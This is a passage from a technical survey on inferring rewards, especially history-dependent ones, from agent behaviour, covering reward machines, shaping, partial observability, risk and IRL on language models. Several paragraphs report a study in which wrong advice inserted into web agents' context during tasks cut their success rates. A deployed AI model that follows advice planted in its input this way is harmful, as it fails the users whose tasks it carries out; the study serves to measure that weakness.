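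Shehab and colleagues gave the solver the agent's exact policy to a depth of eight labels. With three nodes, the solver found only one machine, apart from renumbering. With four nodes, the number in the true machine, more than 1,000 candidates met the conditions. Shehab and colleagues infer that recovering a machine of the true size requires a deeper policy. A deeper policy could eliminate candidates that mispredict the agent at greater depths, but not those that only divide the random behaviour between two nodes differently, because their predictions are the same at every depth.

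Shaping allows a single node to stand for both success and failure. The discount factor in this experiment was 0.99, so a potential of 100 at the success node changes the reward for each step there from 1 to 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0, and adds 99 to the reward for arriving. Both final nodes then give zero reward at each step, so they can merge. The agent still prefers success because it brings a larger reward on arrival.

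This is a problem for the smallest-machine rule even under ideal conditions, because the rule returns a machine with three nodes when the true machine had four. The number of nodes in an inferred machine is best read as a lower bound on the number in the agent's true reward machine.

When the observer also chooses the labels, more reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, which learns the labels as well as the reward machine, calls the problem ill-posed and treats two labelled machines as equivalent if they lead to the same policy after every sequence of states. Equivalent machines can therefore differ in which events matter and in how much reward those events give.

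### Dependence on the state description

All of these results take the state description as given. The same reward is Markovian in the product MDP, where the state includes the machine's node. Hyde and Santos construct such an enlarged state directly from recorded rewards. Designers often enlarge the state by hand, as when the deep Q-networks that learned to play Atari games received several successive frames as one state. If the state were the entire history, every reward would be Markovian.

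Removing information from the state can make a Markovian reward non-Markovian. For example, a driver who dislikes hard braking has a Markovian reward if the state includes the car's speed. If the state includes only the car's position, the reward depends on three successive positions.

One principled choice of state is the smallest description that makes the transitions Markovian. By this rule the driver's reward is Markovian, because the state must include the car's speed to predict its next position. The coffee reward depends on history, because the agent's cell and move are enough to predict its next cell. But the rule also needs a list of what the description has to predict, because a description with only one state has Markovian transitions and predicts nothing. If the list includes the cup in the agent's hand, the state must include it too, and the coffee reward becomes Markovian.

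Using the complete physical state of the world would avoid this choice, but every agent would then have a stationary policy, which would make the question trivial. The complete state includes the agent's memory, and past events can affect the agent's choices only through the traces they leave there or elsewhere in the world.

The input a trained agent receives at each step is a reasonable choice of state, because it separates what the agent can see now from what it has to remember. This choice is still a convention, since a designer can add a "coffee in hand" signal to the input without changing the task.

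No Markovian reward on the three cells explains the maximum-entropy coffee agent. This is true even if a richer state would be a better description.

### Evidence from several environments

An observer who can watch the agent in more than one environment can remove some of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state it reaches. Some ambiguity remains in every environment, because adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number never changes behaviour, and an agent with no preferences can behave in any way. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the transition probabilities freely can resolve the rest of the ambiguity.

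Their method first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair, which reveals the one it prefers. Repeating this with the preferred states finds the best state, and repeating it with the rejected ones finds the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying permanently and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability p and to the best otherwise. Adjusting p until the agent is indifferent shows where the state lies between the two extremes. Each experiment can test all the states at once, so about 20 environments are enough to place 100 states on a scale from 0 to 1 with an accuracy of 0.01.

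Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only add walls to a 10 × 10 grid, where one cell has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. They ran standard IRL on one maze at a time, trying 100 mazes and a range of settings. Even for the best combination, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged more than 5. When the choice of environments is limited, they recommend choosing each new one to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, and prove that this is close to the best strategy.

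Cao and colleagues need only two environments, because the exact probabilities of a maximum-entropy agent contain more information than an optimal agent's choices. The agent must have the same reward R(s, a) in both. The environments have transition probabilities P and P̃ and discount factors γ and γ̃, at least one of which must differ, and the equation

w(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

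must hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant. With estimated policies, the equations must also be well conditioned, or small errors in the policies will cause large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies evidence from several agents.

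Sometimes a single environment is enough. In the corridor, if the reward doesn't depend on the action, one policy determines it up to a constant because the agent's choices link the values of all three cells. Cao and colleagues also prove that knowing the deadline can make it possible to identify a reward that stays the same over time, if the agent can reach every state at a common time and its actions have sufficiently varied effects. The agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches, which helps separate immediate rewards from later ones.

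### Why the discount factor matters

In the corridor, any second discount factor satisfies Cao and colleagues' condition, because shaping cancels only at the discount factor it was designed for. At 0.8 instead of 0.9, an agent that enters the second node of the shaping machine and stays there earns 9 − 4 = 5 instead of 0. The agent therefore has a reason to visit the coffee machine and then avoid the office.

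Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the two versions of the coffee reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, a Boltzmann agent with α = 10 that is in the hallway with coffee goes right with probability 0.87 under either version. At 0.5, it goes right with probability 0.999 under the original reward and 0.82 under the shaped one. An experimenter can mimic a lower discount factor by ending the episode with a fixed probability at each step, provided the agent understands that episodes now end this way.

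An observer who has seen only one policy can't rule out a potential 1,000 times as large, because it would still cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.8, however, it would give the agent a motive worth 5,000 and overwhelm any ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can be as different as possible under a new discount factor, however small the change. Redistribution has the same effect when the transition probabilities change. If slips become twice as common, the reward of 10 for each slip is worth 2 per move on average, while the reward for moving is still worth 1. An observer who is slightly wrong about the discount factor or transition probabilities may therefore infer a badly wrong reward.

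### Whether these remedies work for history-dependent rewards

A reward machine's reward is Markovian in the product MDP, so one could apply Cao and colleagues' theorem there, but changing the transition probabilities helps less than the theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that the reward for an action doesn't depend on where the action leads, whereas a reward machine's reward depends on the label of the next state. The terms of history-dependent shaping cancel along every path, whatever the layout of the building. As long as the discount factor stays at 0.9 and episodes end only at delivery, observing the agent in a new floor plan therefore cannot distinguish the delivery reward from its shaped version.

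New environments can still trigger transitions that the old one never did. Suppose the experimenter adds a button that ends the episode immediately and gives no reward. An optimal agent with the shaped reward would press it as soon as it had coffee, to avoid the penalty for holding it, while an optimal agent with the delivery reward would not. But a third machine, which also subtracts 1 if the agent stops while holding coffee, would produce the same behaviour as the delivery reward.

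Murjani and Patel show how to find such experiments for models of an environment. In one of their examples, the agent sees a cue, left or right, and can then wait or run. One model predicts that running will reveal the same cue again, while the other predicts a random result. An agent that always waits visits every state of the first model without producing evidence that favours either model. Their algorithm runs the two models side by side, searches the situations the agent can reach for an action whose predicted results differ between the models, and returns that action. Its results matched those of an exhaustive check on 3,700 pairs of models. A version for inferred rewards would also have to work out how an agent with each candidate reward would behave in the new environment.

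Changing the discount factor works for small machines. In the corridor with the two-node machine that records the last end visited, the product MDP satisfies Cao and colleagues' condition for any two different discount factors. With more memory, a reward can escape this test as well. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, let Ψ be 0 in the first node and 10 in the second, and at each step pay

0.45 Ψ(next node) − 1.4 Ψ(present node) + Ψ(previous node),

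where 0.45 is the product of the two discount factors and 1.4 is their sum. An agent that enters the second node and stays there receives 4.5, then −9.5, then 0.5 at every later step. The total is 4.5 − 8.55 + 4.05 = 0 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 4.5 − 4.75 + 0.25 = 0 at 0.5. All other paths that start in the first node add up to zero too, so this reward has no effect on behaviour at either discount factor.

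The construction amounts to shaping the reward twice, once for each discount factor. It requires a machine that stores its previous node as well as its current one, which takes up to four nodes instead of two. A tight bound on the number of nodes would rule out the construction. Without a bound, an observer can rule out this particular reward by testing a third discount factor, but a machine that stores one more step can produce the same behaviour at all three.

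## Other causes of history-dependent behaviour

The ambiguities described so far affect even an agent that sees the full state, knows its environment and plans perfectly. If such an agent has a Markovian reward, its policy is stationary, so any dependence on history suggests that its reward is non-Markovian. Real agents rarely meet all of these conditions. An agent that fails one of them can act differently in the same state after different histories even if its reward is Markovian, and a reward machine may then fit its behaviour well.

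### Hidden facts about the environment

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only an observation z that depends on the hidden state. Its reward R(s, a) is still Markovian. But because it doesn't know s, it has to act on its belief b, which gives the probability of each state in light of everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation z, the belief becomes

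b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where O(z | s′, a) is the probability of observing z after action a has led to s′. The past influences the agent's choice because it is evidence about the present.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) uses the classic Tiger problem, in which an agent stands in front of two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. If the agent has heard the tiger on the left once, opening the right door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it has heard the tiger there twice, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.97 and the expected reward to 6.7. The agent therefore listens again after one sound and opens the door after two, although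 the tiger has not moved.

Their Heaven/Hell problem looks more like the coffee task. One goal, heaven, gives a reward of 1, and the other, hell, gives −1. The agent always sees its own position, but only a priest in another part of the map can tell it which goal is which. It visits the priest because guessing has an expected reward of 0, though heaven gives the same reward without the visit. After the visit, the agent passes back through the same positions in the opposite direction. An observer who records only positions could therefore fit a reward machine that gives a reward for reaching a goal only after a visit to the priest.

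Choi and Kim extend IRL to partially observable problems. They represent the expert's policy as a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node prescribes an action and each observation determines the next node. They then look for a reward R(s, a) under which no small change to the controller would improve the policy. Many rewards meet this condition, so they prefer one that has few non-zero values and makes the changed controllers clearly worse.

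In the Heaven/Hell problem, the expert's controller has 18 nodes, and the simplest method would have to compare it with about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ alternatives. Using a theorem about POMDPs reduced this number to 3,260, and the computation took about six seconds. In four of five test problems, including Heaven/Hell, the best policy for the inferred reward did as well as the expert under the true reward.

A controller with 18 nodes can thus result from a reward that has no memory at all. But the method requires the observer to know the hidden states, how they change and what the agent can observe of them. An observer who doesn't realize that anything is hidden from the agent cannot apply it. (Thirst in the mice was the opposite case, a variable that the agent knew and the observer did not record.)

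A sign at the start showing where heaven is would distinguish the two explanations. An agent that only wants to reach heaven would stop visiting the priest, while an agent that gets its reward only after a visit would still go. The Tiger problem allows a test that gives the agent no new information. Hearing the tiger once on each side returns the belief to one half, so the agent should then act as it did at the start. If an agent acts differently after two histories that lead to the same belief, uncertainty about the hidden state cannot explain the difference.

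### Reward machines that store facts

A reward machine can serve as the agent's memory in a partially observable environment. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that moves between three rooms and sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear at random in the red or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1.

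They compare three machines for this task, all of which pay exactly the same rewards. The smallest pays 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie and remembers nothing useful. The largest has four nodes: "no cookie", "cookie in red or blue", "cookie in red" and "cookie in blue". Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine like this perfect, which means that the current observation o, node u and action a predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does:

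P(o′, r | history, a) = P(o′, r | o, u, a).

They prove that an optimal policy based on the observation and the node of a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem.

Their learning algorithm looks for a machine whose nodes narrow down which labels can come next. It searches without using the rewards, then fills them in by averaging the rewards the agent received. The nodes therefore record where the cookie is, and the value of eating it is the same at every node.

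In the hallway, this agent heads for the red room after some histories and for the blue room after others, so an observer would find negative examples. The observer would be mistaken to conclude from them that the agent's reward needs several nodes.

The observer can avoid this mistake by checking whether the nodes help to predict what the agent will see next. They do in the cookie environment, and once the transition probabilities can depend on the node, a reward that is the same at every node explains the policy. The nodes do not help in the coffee corridor, because the same move from the same cell always leads to the same next cell. This check would miss a hidden fact that affects only the reward, such as the cup in the agent's hand. In that case, whether the reward is Markovian depends on whether the state description includes that fact.

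### Learning during an episode

An agent may also start out not knowing how its environment works. Suppose it can pull either of two levers, and each gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability. If the agent initially considers every probability equally likely, its estimate for a lever after k rewards in n pulls is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the first pull gives no reward, the estimate for that lever falls to 1/3 while the estimate for the untried lever stays at 1/2, so the agent switches. If the first pull gives a reward, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the agent stays. The agent's next choice depends on the last result, even though the levers have not changed and a reward is always worth 1.

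This is a form of partial observability in which the hidden state never changes, so the effect of each event fades as evidence accumulates. After 70 payments in 100 pulls, one more failure lowers the agent's estimate only from 0.696 to 0.689. By contrast, a coffee agent on its thousandth delivery still turns towards the office after fetching coffee. An observer can therefore distinguish learning from a non-Markovian reward by comparing early and late behaviour, or by telling the agent the probabilities in advance. Neither test is conclusive if the environment keeps changing, because the agent then has to keep learning.

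### Habit and repetition

A habit makes an agent more likely to repeat what it has done before, whatever the consequences. The agent in the earlier example has two equally good actions and repeats its last one with probability 0.6. A maximum-entropy agent with λ = 0.1 would behave the same way if it received a bonus of 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.04 for each repetition.

The two explanations predict different behaviour if someone pays the agent 0.2 each time it switches. Once it knows about the payment, an agent that values repetition at 0.04 should repeat its last action with probability 0.17, whereas an agent whose habit does not respond to reward will still repeat it with probability 0.6. Many habits probably respond partially, and the size of the response then indicates how much of the repetition a reward could explain.

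Some habits depend on the agent's own moves rather than on the events that a reward machine reads. To test for this in the corridor, an experimenter could carry the agent to the coffee machine and back. The reward machine reads the label c whether the agent walks or is carried, so an agent with the delivery reward should now turn right. The trip would not affect a habit of repeating moves, because the agent made no moves during it.

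Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) offer some evidence in *The Compliance Trap* on how earlier actions affect language-model agents. They gave agents short passages of plausible but wrong advice during tasks on websites. Advice present at every step lowered the success rate of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 20.8 percentage points, but advice that appeared only after the first few steps had little effect.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent had already committed to a course of action by then. However, the typical task took only about seven steps, so late advice had fewer decisions left to influence. An agent might also have good reason to distrust advice that contradicts what it has already seen. The result is therefore weak evidence of habit.

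### Risk and the running total

So far, agents have maximized the expected value of their return. An agent that also cares about risk may need to keep track of how much it has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe such an agent as maximizing

E [ U( Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ) ],

where r is a Markovian reward and U is an increasing function called the utility. If U is linear, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. A concave U makes the agent averse to risk, and a convex U makes it seek risk.

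In their example, a person chooses between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the safe option if they have earned nothing so far and to gamble if they already have €1,000. Suppose the gamble succeeds half the time and U is the square root:

| Earned so far | Utility of the safe option | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
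| €0 | √50 = 7.07 | ½√0 + ½√150 = 6.12 | Safe |
| €1,000 | √1,050 = 32.40 | ½√1,000 + ½√1,150 = 32.77 | Gamble |

The available options are the same in both rows, but the best choice differs.

One can plan for such an agent by adding the running total of rewards, y, to the state and giving a reward of U(y) at the end. The pairs (s, y) form a product much like that of an environment and a reward machine, with the total in place of the machine's node. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, so Lazzati and Metelli round the rewards to a grid.

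In one study, researchers asked 15 members of their own laboratory what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, for various states, steps and running totals. Ten gave answers that depended on the running total. This shows that the effect is easy to produce, but a questionnaire that varies the total may encourage people to take it into account.

Such an agent also needs no memory beyond the running total. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli prove that for any policy, however it uses history, some policy based only on the state, the step number and the running total has exactly the same distribution of returns. This second policy takes each action with the original policy's average probability over all histories that share those three values. The proof parallels the equal-frequency theorem, with the total added to the state. Rounding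 the rewards to multiples of θ introduces an error of at most Hθ in Wasserstein distance over an episode of H steps, which is 0.05 when H = 5 and θ = 0.01.

An observer who knows r can therefore look for two histories with the same state, step and total. If the agent clearly prefers different actions after them, its attitude to risk cannot be the reason. Another test is to remove chance from the environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if all transitions are deterministic, U does not affect which policies are optimal, because an increasing function never changes which total is largest. The coffee corridor is deterministic, so risk cannot explain why an optimal agent reverses direction there.

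Whether a risk-sensitive agent has a history-dependent objective is partly a matter of description. Its reward r is Markovian, and only the way it evaluates the total is unusual. But one can also express the same objective as a reward at each step of

U(y + r) − U(y),

since these differences add up to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant. With the square root, earning €50 is worth 7.07 to someone who has nothing and 0.78 to someone who has €1,000. This is a history-dependent reward in the sense used throughout, and no behaviour can distinguish it from the combination of r and U, because both rank all policies in the same way.

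This objective is still very different from delivering coffee. The agent is indifferent to the order in which it earned its money, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Separating the reward r from the utility U also helps with prediction, since the same attitude to risk may apply to new tasks. Lazzati and Metelli warn, however, that even when r is known, several utilities can fit the behaviour in one environment and imply different behaviour in another.

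Lazzati and Metelli point out that when r is unknown, the observer can't simply add the running total to the state and use ordinary IRL, because the total can't be computed. The state would instead have to include the entire sequence of past states and actions, which would make the number of states enormous.

### Discounting that is not exponential

Skalse and Abate note that most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, although much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, for example by giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Suppose an agent can choose at a fork between a reward of 10 immediately and a reward of 15 one step later. If it starts at the fork, it compares 10 with 15/2 = 7.5 and takes the 10. If it makes its plan five steps before the fork, it compares 10/6 = 1.67 with 15/7 = 2.14 and decides to wait for the 15.

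An agent that keeps to its plan will therefore act differently at the fork depending on when it set out. If it makes a new plan at every step, it will always take the 10, and its policy will be stationary. Hyperbolic discounting thus produces history dependence only when combined with some form of commitment. The committed agent's choice depends on how long ago it made the plan, so the choice should stay the same if an observer varies what happened on the way but not the time taken.

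### Why behaviour does not separate reward from planning

All of these explanations keep the reward Markovian and change how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this link the planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. If the planner is unrestricted, every reward belongs to such a pair, because p can return π for every reward.

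Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that always returns π;
- a reward of 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for all others, with a planner that maximizes immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimizes immediate reward.

They assume that the policy depends only on the state, but note that the state may encode the whole history, so the result covers the choice between Markovian and history-dependent rewards. For example, an optimal coffee agent could have a Markovian reward for reaching the office and a false belief that the office stays locked until it has been to the coffee machine.

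This belief seems far-fetched, but a preference for simple explanations cannot be relied on to exclude it or the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Running the planner from the simplest pair that fits the policy π on that pair's reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. In any reasonable programming language, the degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds very little complexity, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to avoid.

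Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, as a conjecture, that a sensible account of a human is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is less persuasive for a small artificial agent, whose planner may take one line to describe, but the sensible and degenerate accounts are still nearly tied in complexity.

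The proof works because a degenerate explanation can contain the sensible one. "Work out what an agent that wanted to deliver coffee would do, then do that" is a short program for an agent that wants nothing. It also makes the right predictions in every new environment, so further observation can't rule it out. In the corridor comparison, the delivery reward could be the better explanation only because the alternative was a table with a separate parameter for each probability. Using such a table already assumed something about how an agent without a goal would work.

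Researchers usually respond by restricting the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite methods by Evans and colleagues that infer preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and an extension by Cundy and Filan to agents that plan hierarchically. Shah and colleagues instead learned the planner from data, though Skalse and Abate report that this approach met significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the agent led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. These results support using better planning models, but each model still rests on assumptions that do not come from the behaviour alone.

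Another reply is to use evidence other than the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. They infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For a trained network, an engineer may have more direct evidence, such as what inputs it receives and whether it has memory. For example, a network without memory cannot keep a running total unless it leaves traces of the total in its surroundings.

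### Changing what the agent knows and remembers

Experiments cannot rule out a planner that ignores the reward, since such a planner could reproduce the agent's response to any experiment. However, they can distinguish between the more specific causes described above. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) demonstrates this with two trained agents in a T-shaped maze. A tile of grass or sand at the start indicates which arm contains the reward. The agents can see only one tile around them, so they have to retain this information until they reach the junction.

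Déletang and colleagues tested two agents, one with an internal memory and one without. Both reached the correct arm at least 97% of the time. The researchers suspected that the agent without a memory was using its position as one, by walking along the wall on the side it would later need. To test this, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway through. The agent with a memory still reached the correct arm with probability 0.996, but the other agent's probability fell to 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. That agent's policy depended only on what it could currently see, and its position carried the information about the past.

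In a related experiment, the floor type and the reward's location always matched during one agent's training. When Déletang and colleagues moved the reward independently of the floor, that agent reached it only about half the time, while an agent trained on all combinations reached it 99.6% of the time. A history-dependent reward inferred from behaviour may similarly refer to the wrong event if two events always occurred together.

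Different interventions test different explanations:

| Intervention | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Show a forgetful agent the relevant past events | It acts the same whatever the record shows | A reward that makes those events matter to its choice, if the agent understands the record |
| Reveal the hidden facts | Its choices still depend on the past | Uncertainty about those facts as the only cause |
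| Reveal the hidden facts | Its choices no longer depend on the past | A reward that makes the past events matter in themselves |
| Make every outcome certain | Its preferred action still changes with the past | Attitude to risk as the only cause |
| Carry the agent through the events | It acts as if it had made the moves itself | A habit based on its own moves as the only cause |
| Replace its memory but keep the state fixed | Its choice follows the new memory | Traces in the environment as the only cause |
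| Replace its memory but keep the state fixed | Its choice stays the same | Dependence on the part of memory that was replaced |

The first intervention is useful when an agent appears to ignore history. For example, a coffee agent without memory does best by choosing left or right at random in the hallway, so it looks like an agent with no preference. If a light showed whether the agent had coffee, the agent could go left when the light was off and right when it was on. However, a trained agent may not respond to a light it never encountered in training, so the experimenter would first have to teach it what the light means.

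An agent's response to a record of past events does not prove that it values those events. Chen and colleagues kept the task and random seed fixed and varied only the text they added to their language-model agents' runs. When that text gave wrong advice, the agent's first action followed it between 63% and 72% of the time, depending on the model. In the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice, its success rate fell from 49.0% without the advice to 23.5% with it. Text about a different task on the same website changed success rates by no more than three percentage points. The advice evidently changed how the agents tried to complete their tasks, and we need not suppose that it changed their goals.

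Déletang and colleagues changed only the environment and the agents' behaviour, but they note that an experimenter can also alter an agent's internal state. In the corridor, one could record the agent's memory when it is in the hallway with coffee, then copy that memory into the same agent when it is in the hallway without coffee. If the agent then turned right, the copied memory would be enough to make it change direction. The test would not show whether the memory represents a fact about the world or a stage in a task that the agent values.

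What the agent does next can help answer that question. Suppose an experimenter changes the cookie agent's memory from "cookie in red" to "cookie in blue". The agent will go to the blue room and find nothing there. If it treats its memory as evidence, it may then try the red room, whereas an agent that is rewarded for visiting the blue room has no such reason to look elsewhere. It would be less informative if the agent failed to correct its memory. An agent that relied on the four-node machine might stay at the node "cookie in blue" simply because its training never included an empty blue room at that node.

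## Tests on trained reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

Interventions like these are easiest on trained networks, which an experimenter can stop, alter and restart. The experimenter also knows the reward used to train the network and can compare it with the inferred one. Few researchers have used these advantages to study history-dependent rewards. The closest attempt is an experiment with a simulated robot arm in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*.

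### A robot arm with a changing target

The arm has two joints and must bring its tip to a target. Shehab and colleagues wanted it to visit three targets in order, so whenever the arm reached the active target, their program switched to the next one. They trained the policy for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each step, the policy chose one of five torques for each joint, for 25 possible actions in total. Its observation included the active target, and its training reward depended on the distance to that target.

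This reward is Markovian with respect to the policy's observations. The policy was also a feed-forward network without memory, so it could not track which targets it had already visited.

The observer's record, however, left out the target and included only the two joint angles, rounded to 10°, and the two angular velocities, rounded to 0.25 radians per second, which gives about 17.4 million states. Shehab and colleagues recorded a million trajectories and applied the finite-sample version of their method. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the comparisons wrongly indicated that two histories lead to different nodes. The solver still recovered the intended machine, in two versions that differ only in node numbering.

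The machine correctly describes the order of the targets, but the memory was in the experimenters' program rather than in the policy. An observer who sees only the joints would see the arm leave the same position in different directions, depending on which targets it has already reached. If the state had included the active target, these differences would have disappeared and a single node would have been enough.

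Two changes would test whether the program or the policy keeps track of the arm's progress. If the program left the first target in place after the arm reached it, this policy should stay there, while an agent whose goal was to visit all three targets and that remembered its progress should move on. If the program showed the targets in reverse order, this policy should follow them in that order.

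The experiment shows that the method can handle continuous motion and a learned policy. Its search for nodes assumes only that behaviour depends on history through some machine, which is true of the arm and the program together. But even a perfectly recovered machine may describe an agent's surroundings rather than its objective.

Because the state is rounded, two histories can also lead to the same state with the arm in slightly different positions, and a policy that responds to the exact position may then act differently. Shehab and colleagues prevented this by having the policy choose its action as if the arm were at the centre of the rounded state. Someone observing another person's agent usually can't make this change to the policy.

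The number of states also limits what the data can show. If every trajectory lasted the full 160 steps of a training episode, a million trajectories would provide an average of about nine steps per state. With 25 actions and a threshold of 0.05, the confidence bound requires at least 43 visits to a state after each history, even if the two policies are completely different. So the evidence must have come from a small share of states that the arm visited often.

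An appendix to the same paper measures how well the fitted rewards explain the mice's behaviour. About 92% of the action probabilities in the estimated policy were zero, so Shehab and colleagues raised the smallest ones to 0.05 before fitting rewards. With a two-node machine, the policy predicted from the fitted rewards was at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's policy, compared with 2.71 for a three-node machine and 2.97 for a uniformly random policy. The two-node structure is plausible, but the rewards explained the mice's moves only a little better than chance.

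### What counts as the state of a language model

For language models, the choice of state can determine whether the reward is Markovian before anyone collects data. *rePIRL* (2026), which infers rewards for the steps of a model's reasoning, uses the standard token-level MDP. The state is the prompt and all the tokens (words or parts of words) the model has written so far. Each action is the next token, which the environment adds to the text.

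A reward in this MDP could depend on the first word of the text or the order of two sentences and still be Markovian, because the state contains the whole text. Negative examples are impossible because each text can be produced in only one way, so no two histories end in the same state.

The rewards themselves remain ambiguous. Without discounting, the formula of Cao and colleagues becomes

λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

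where s′ is the text after the model has added token a. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this decomposition to derive a reward for every token from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means that it learned to imitate example answers. This model never received a reward during that training. Since shaping can also move reward from one token to another, these rewards do not show which parts of an answer the model cares about.

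The distinction between the two kinds of reward becomes useful again if the observer chooses a coarser state, such as the files a coding agent edits or the board in a game a model plays. If the observer records only the files' contents, reading a file doesn't change the state, so an agent that edits the code differently after reading the instructions provides a negative example. The agent's reward might require it to read the instructions before editing. Or the agent might care only about passing the tests, and have learned from the instructions what the tests check.

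A model's behaviour may also depend on history only because the model tracks the state poorly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested transformers trained to predict the next move in records of Othello games. The legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is. Yet when two openings led to the same board, the model trained on real games usually failed to treat them as equivalent. The paper also gave large language models a logic puzzle in which different sets of statements leave the same possibilities open. No model treated such sets as equivalent more than 40% of the time, although most could solve the puzzle when it was fully specified.

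An observer who recorded only the board or the remaining possibilities would find many negative examples here, but there is no reason to attribute them to a history-dependent reward. One possible check is to look inside the model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trains linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the position on a chessboard from the model's internal activity. If a probe predicts different boards after two move sequences that reach the same position, poor tracking of the board could explain why the model plays differently. That explanation is less likely if the probe predicts the same board both times.

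*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a coarse state. It converts the trajectories of language-model agents into an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and infers a reward r(s, a) from trajectories of mixed quality. Another language model can rank these trajectories. Since the aim is to improve the agents, the framework assumes a Markovian reward and does not test whether earlier events matter. Arghal and colleagues think the assumptions behind IRL are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

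### Inferring the rewards that trained language models

Most IRL studies of language models test whether IRL can recover a reward used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model trained on human judgements scores a language model's responses, and the language model learns to produce higher-scoring responses. Experimenters can replace the human judgements with an automatic score, which gives them a known reward to compare with the inferred one.

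In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then looked for a linear function of each model's internal features that scored non-toxic outputs higher than toxic ones. The reward inferred from the smaller model correctly classified 84% of 500 test sentences, half of which were toxic, and the reward inferred from the larger model correctly classified 89%.

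These figures are weaker evidence about the models' objectives than they seem. On one benchmark, RLHF reduced the larger model's probability of producing toxic text only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so its behaviour contained little evidence of a reward against toxicity. Yet its inferred reward classified sentences better than the smaller model's did. Since the algorithm compared non-toxic sentences with toxic ones, the inferred reward's accuracy probably depended more on the internal features and the selection of sentences than on the objective the model learned in training.

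The inferred reward was also far from unique. Over 60 rounds of fitting, eight versions of the reward inferred for the smaller model had similarly high accuracy, but some mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a task. However, it leaves unclear which version describes the trained model's objective.

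Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They used models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and treated each response as a single action. For a pair of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original, the probability that the trained model's response is preferable is

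P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])).

Here φ(o) is a list of features of response o, θ contains the weights to infer, and α is a fixed constant. The reward depends only on the response, so it can't represent a preference for different answers to different prompts. On a test of helpfulness, the inferred reward matched the known preference in 72.5% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion.

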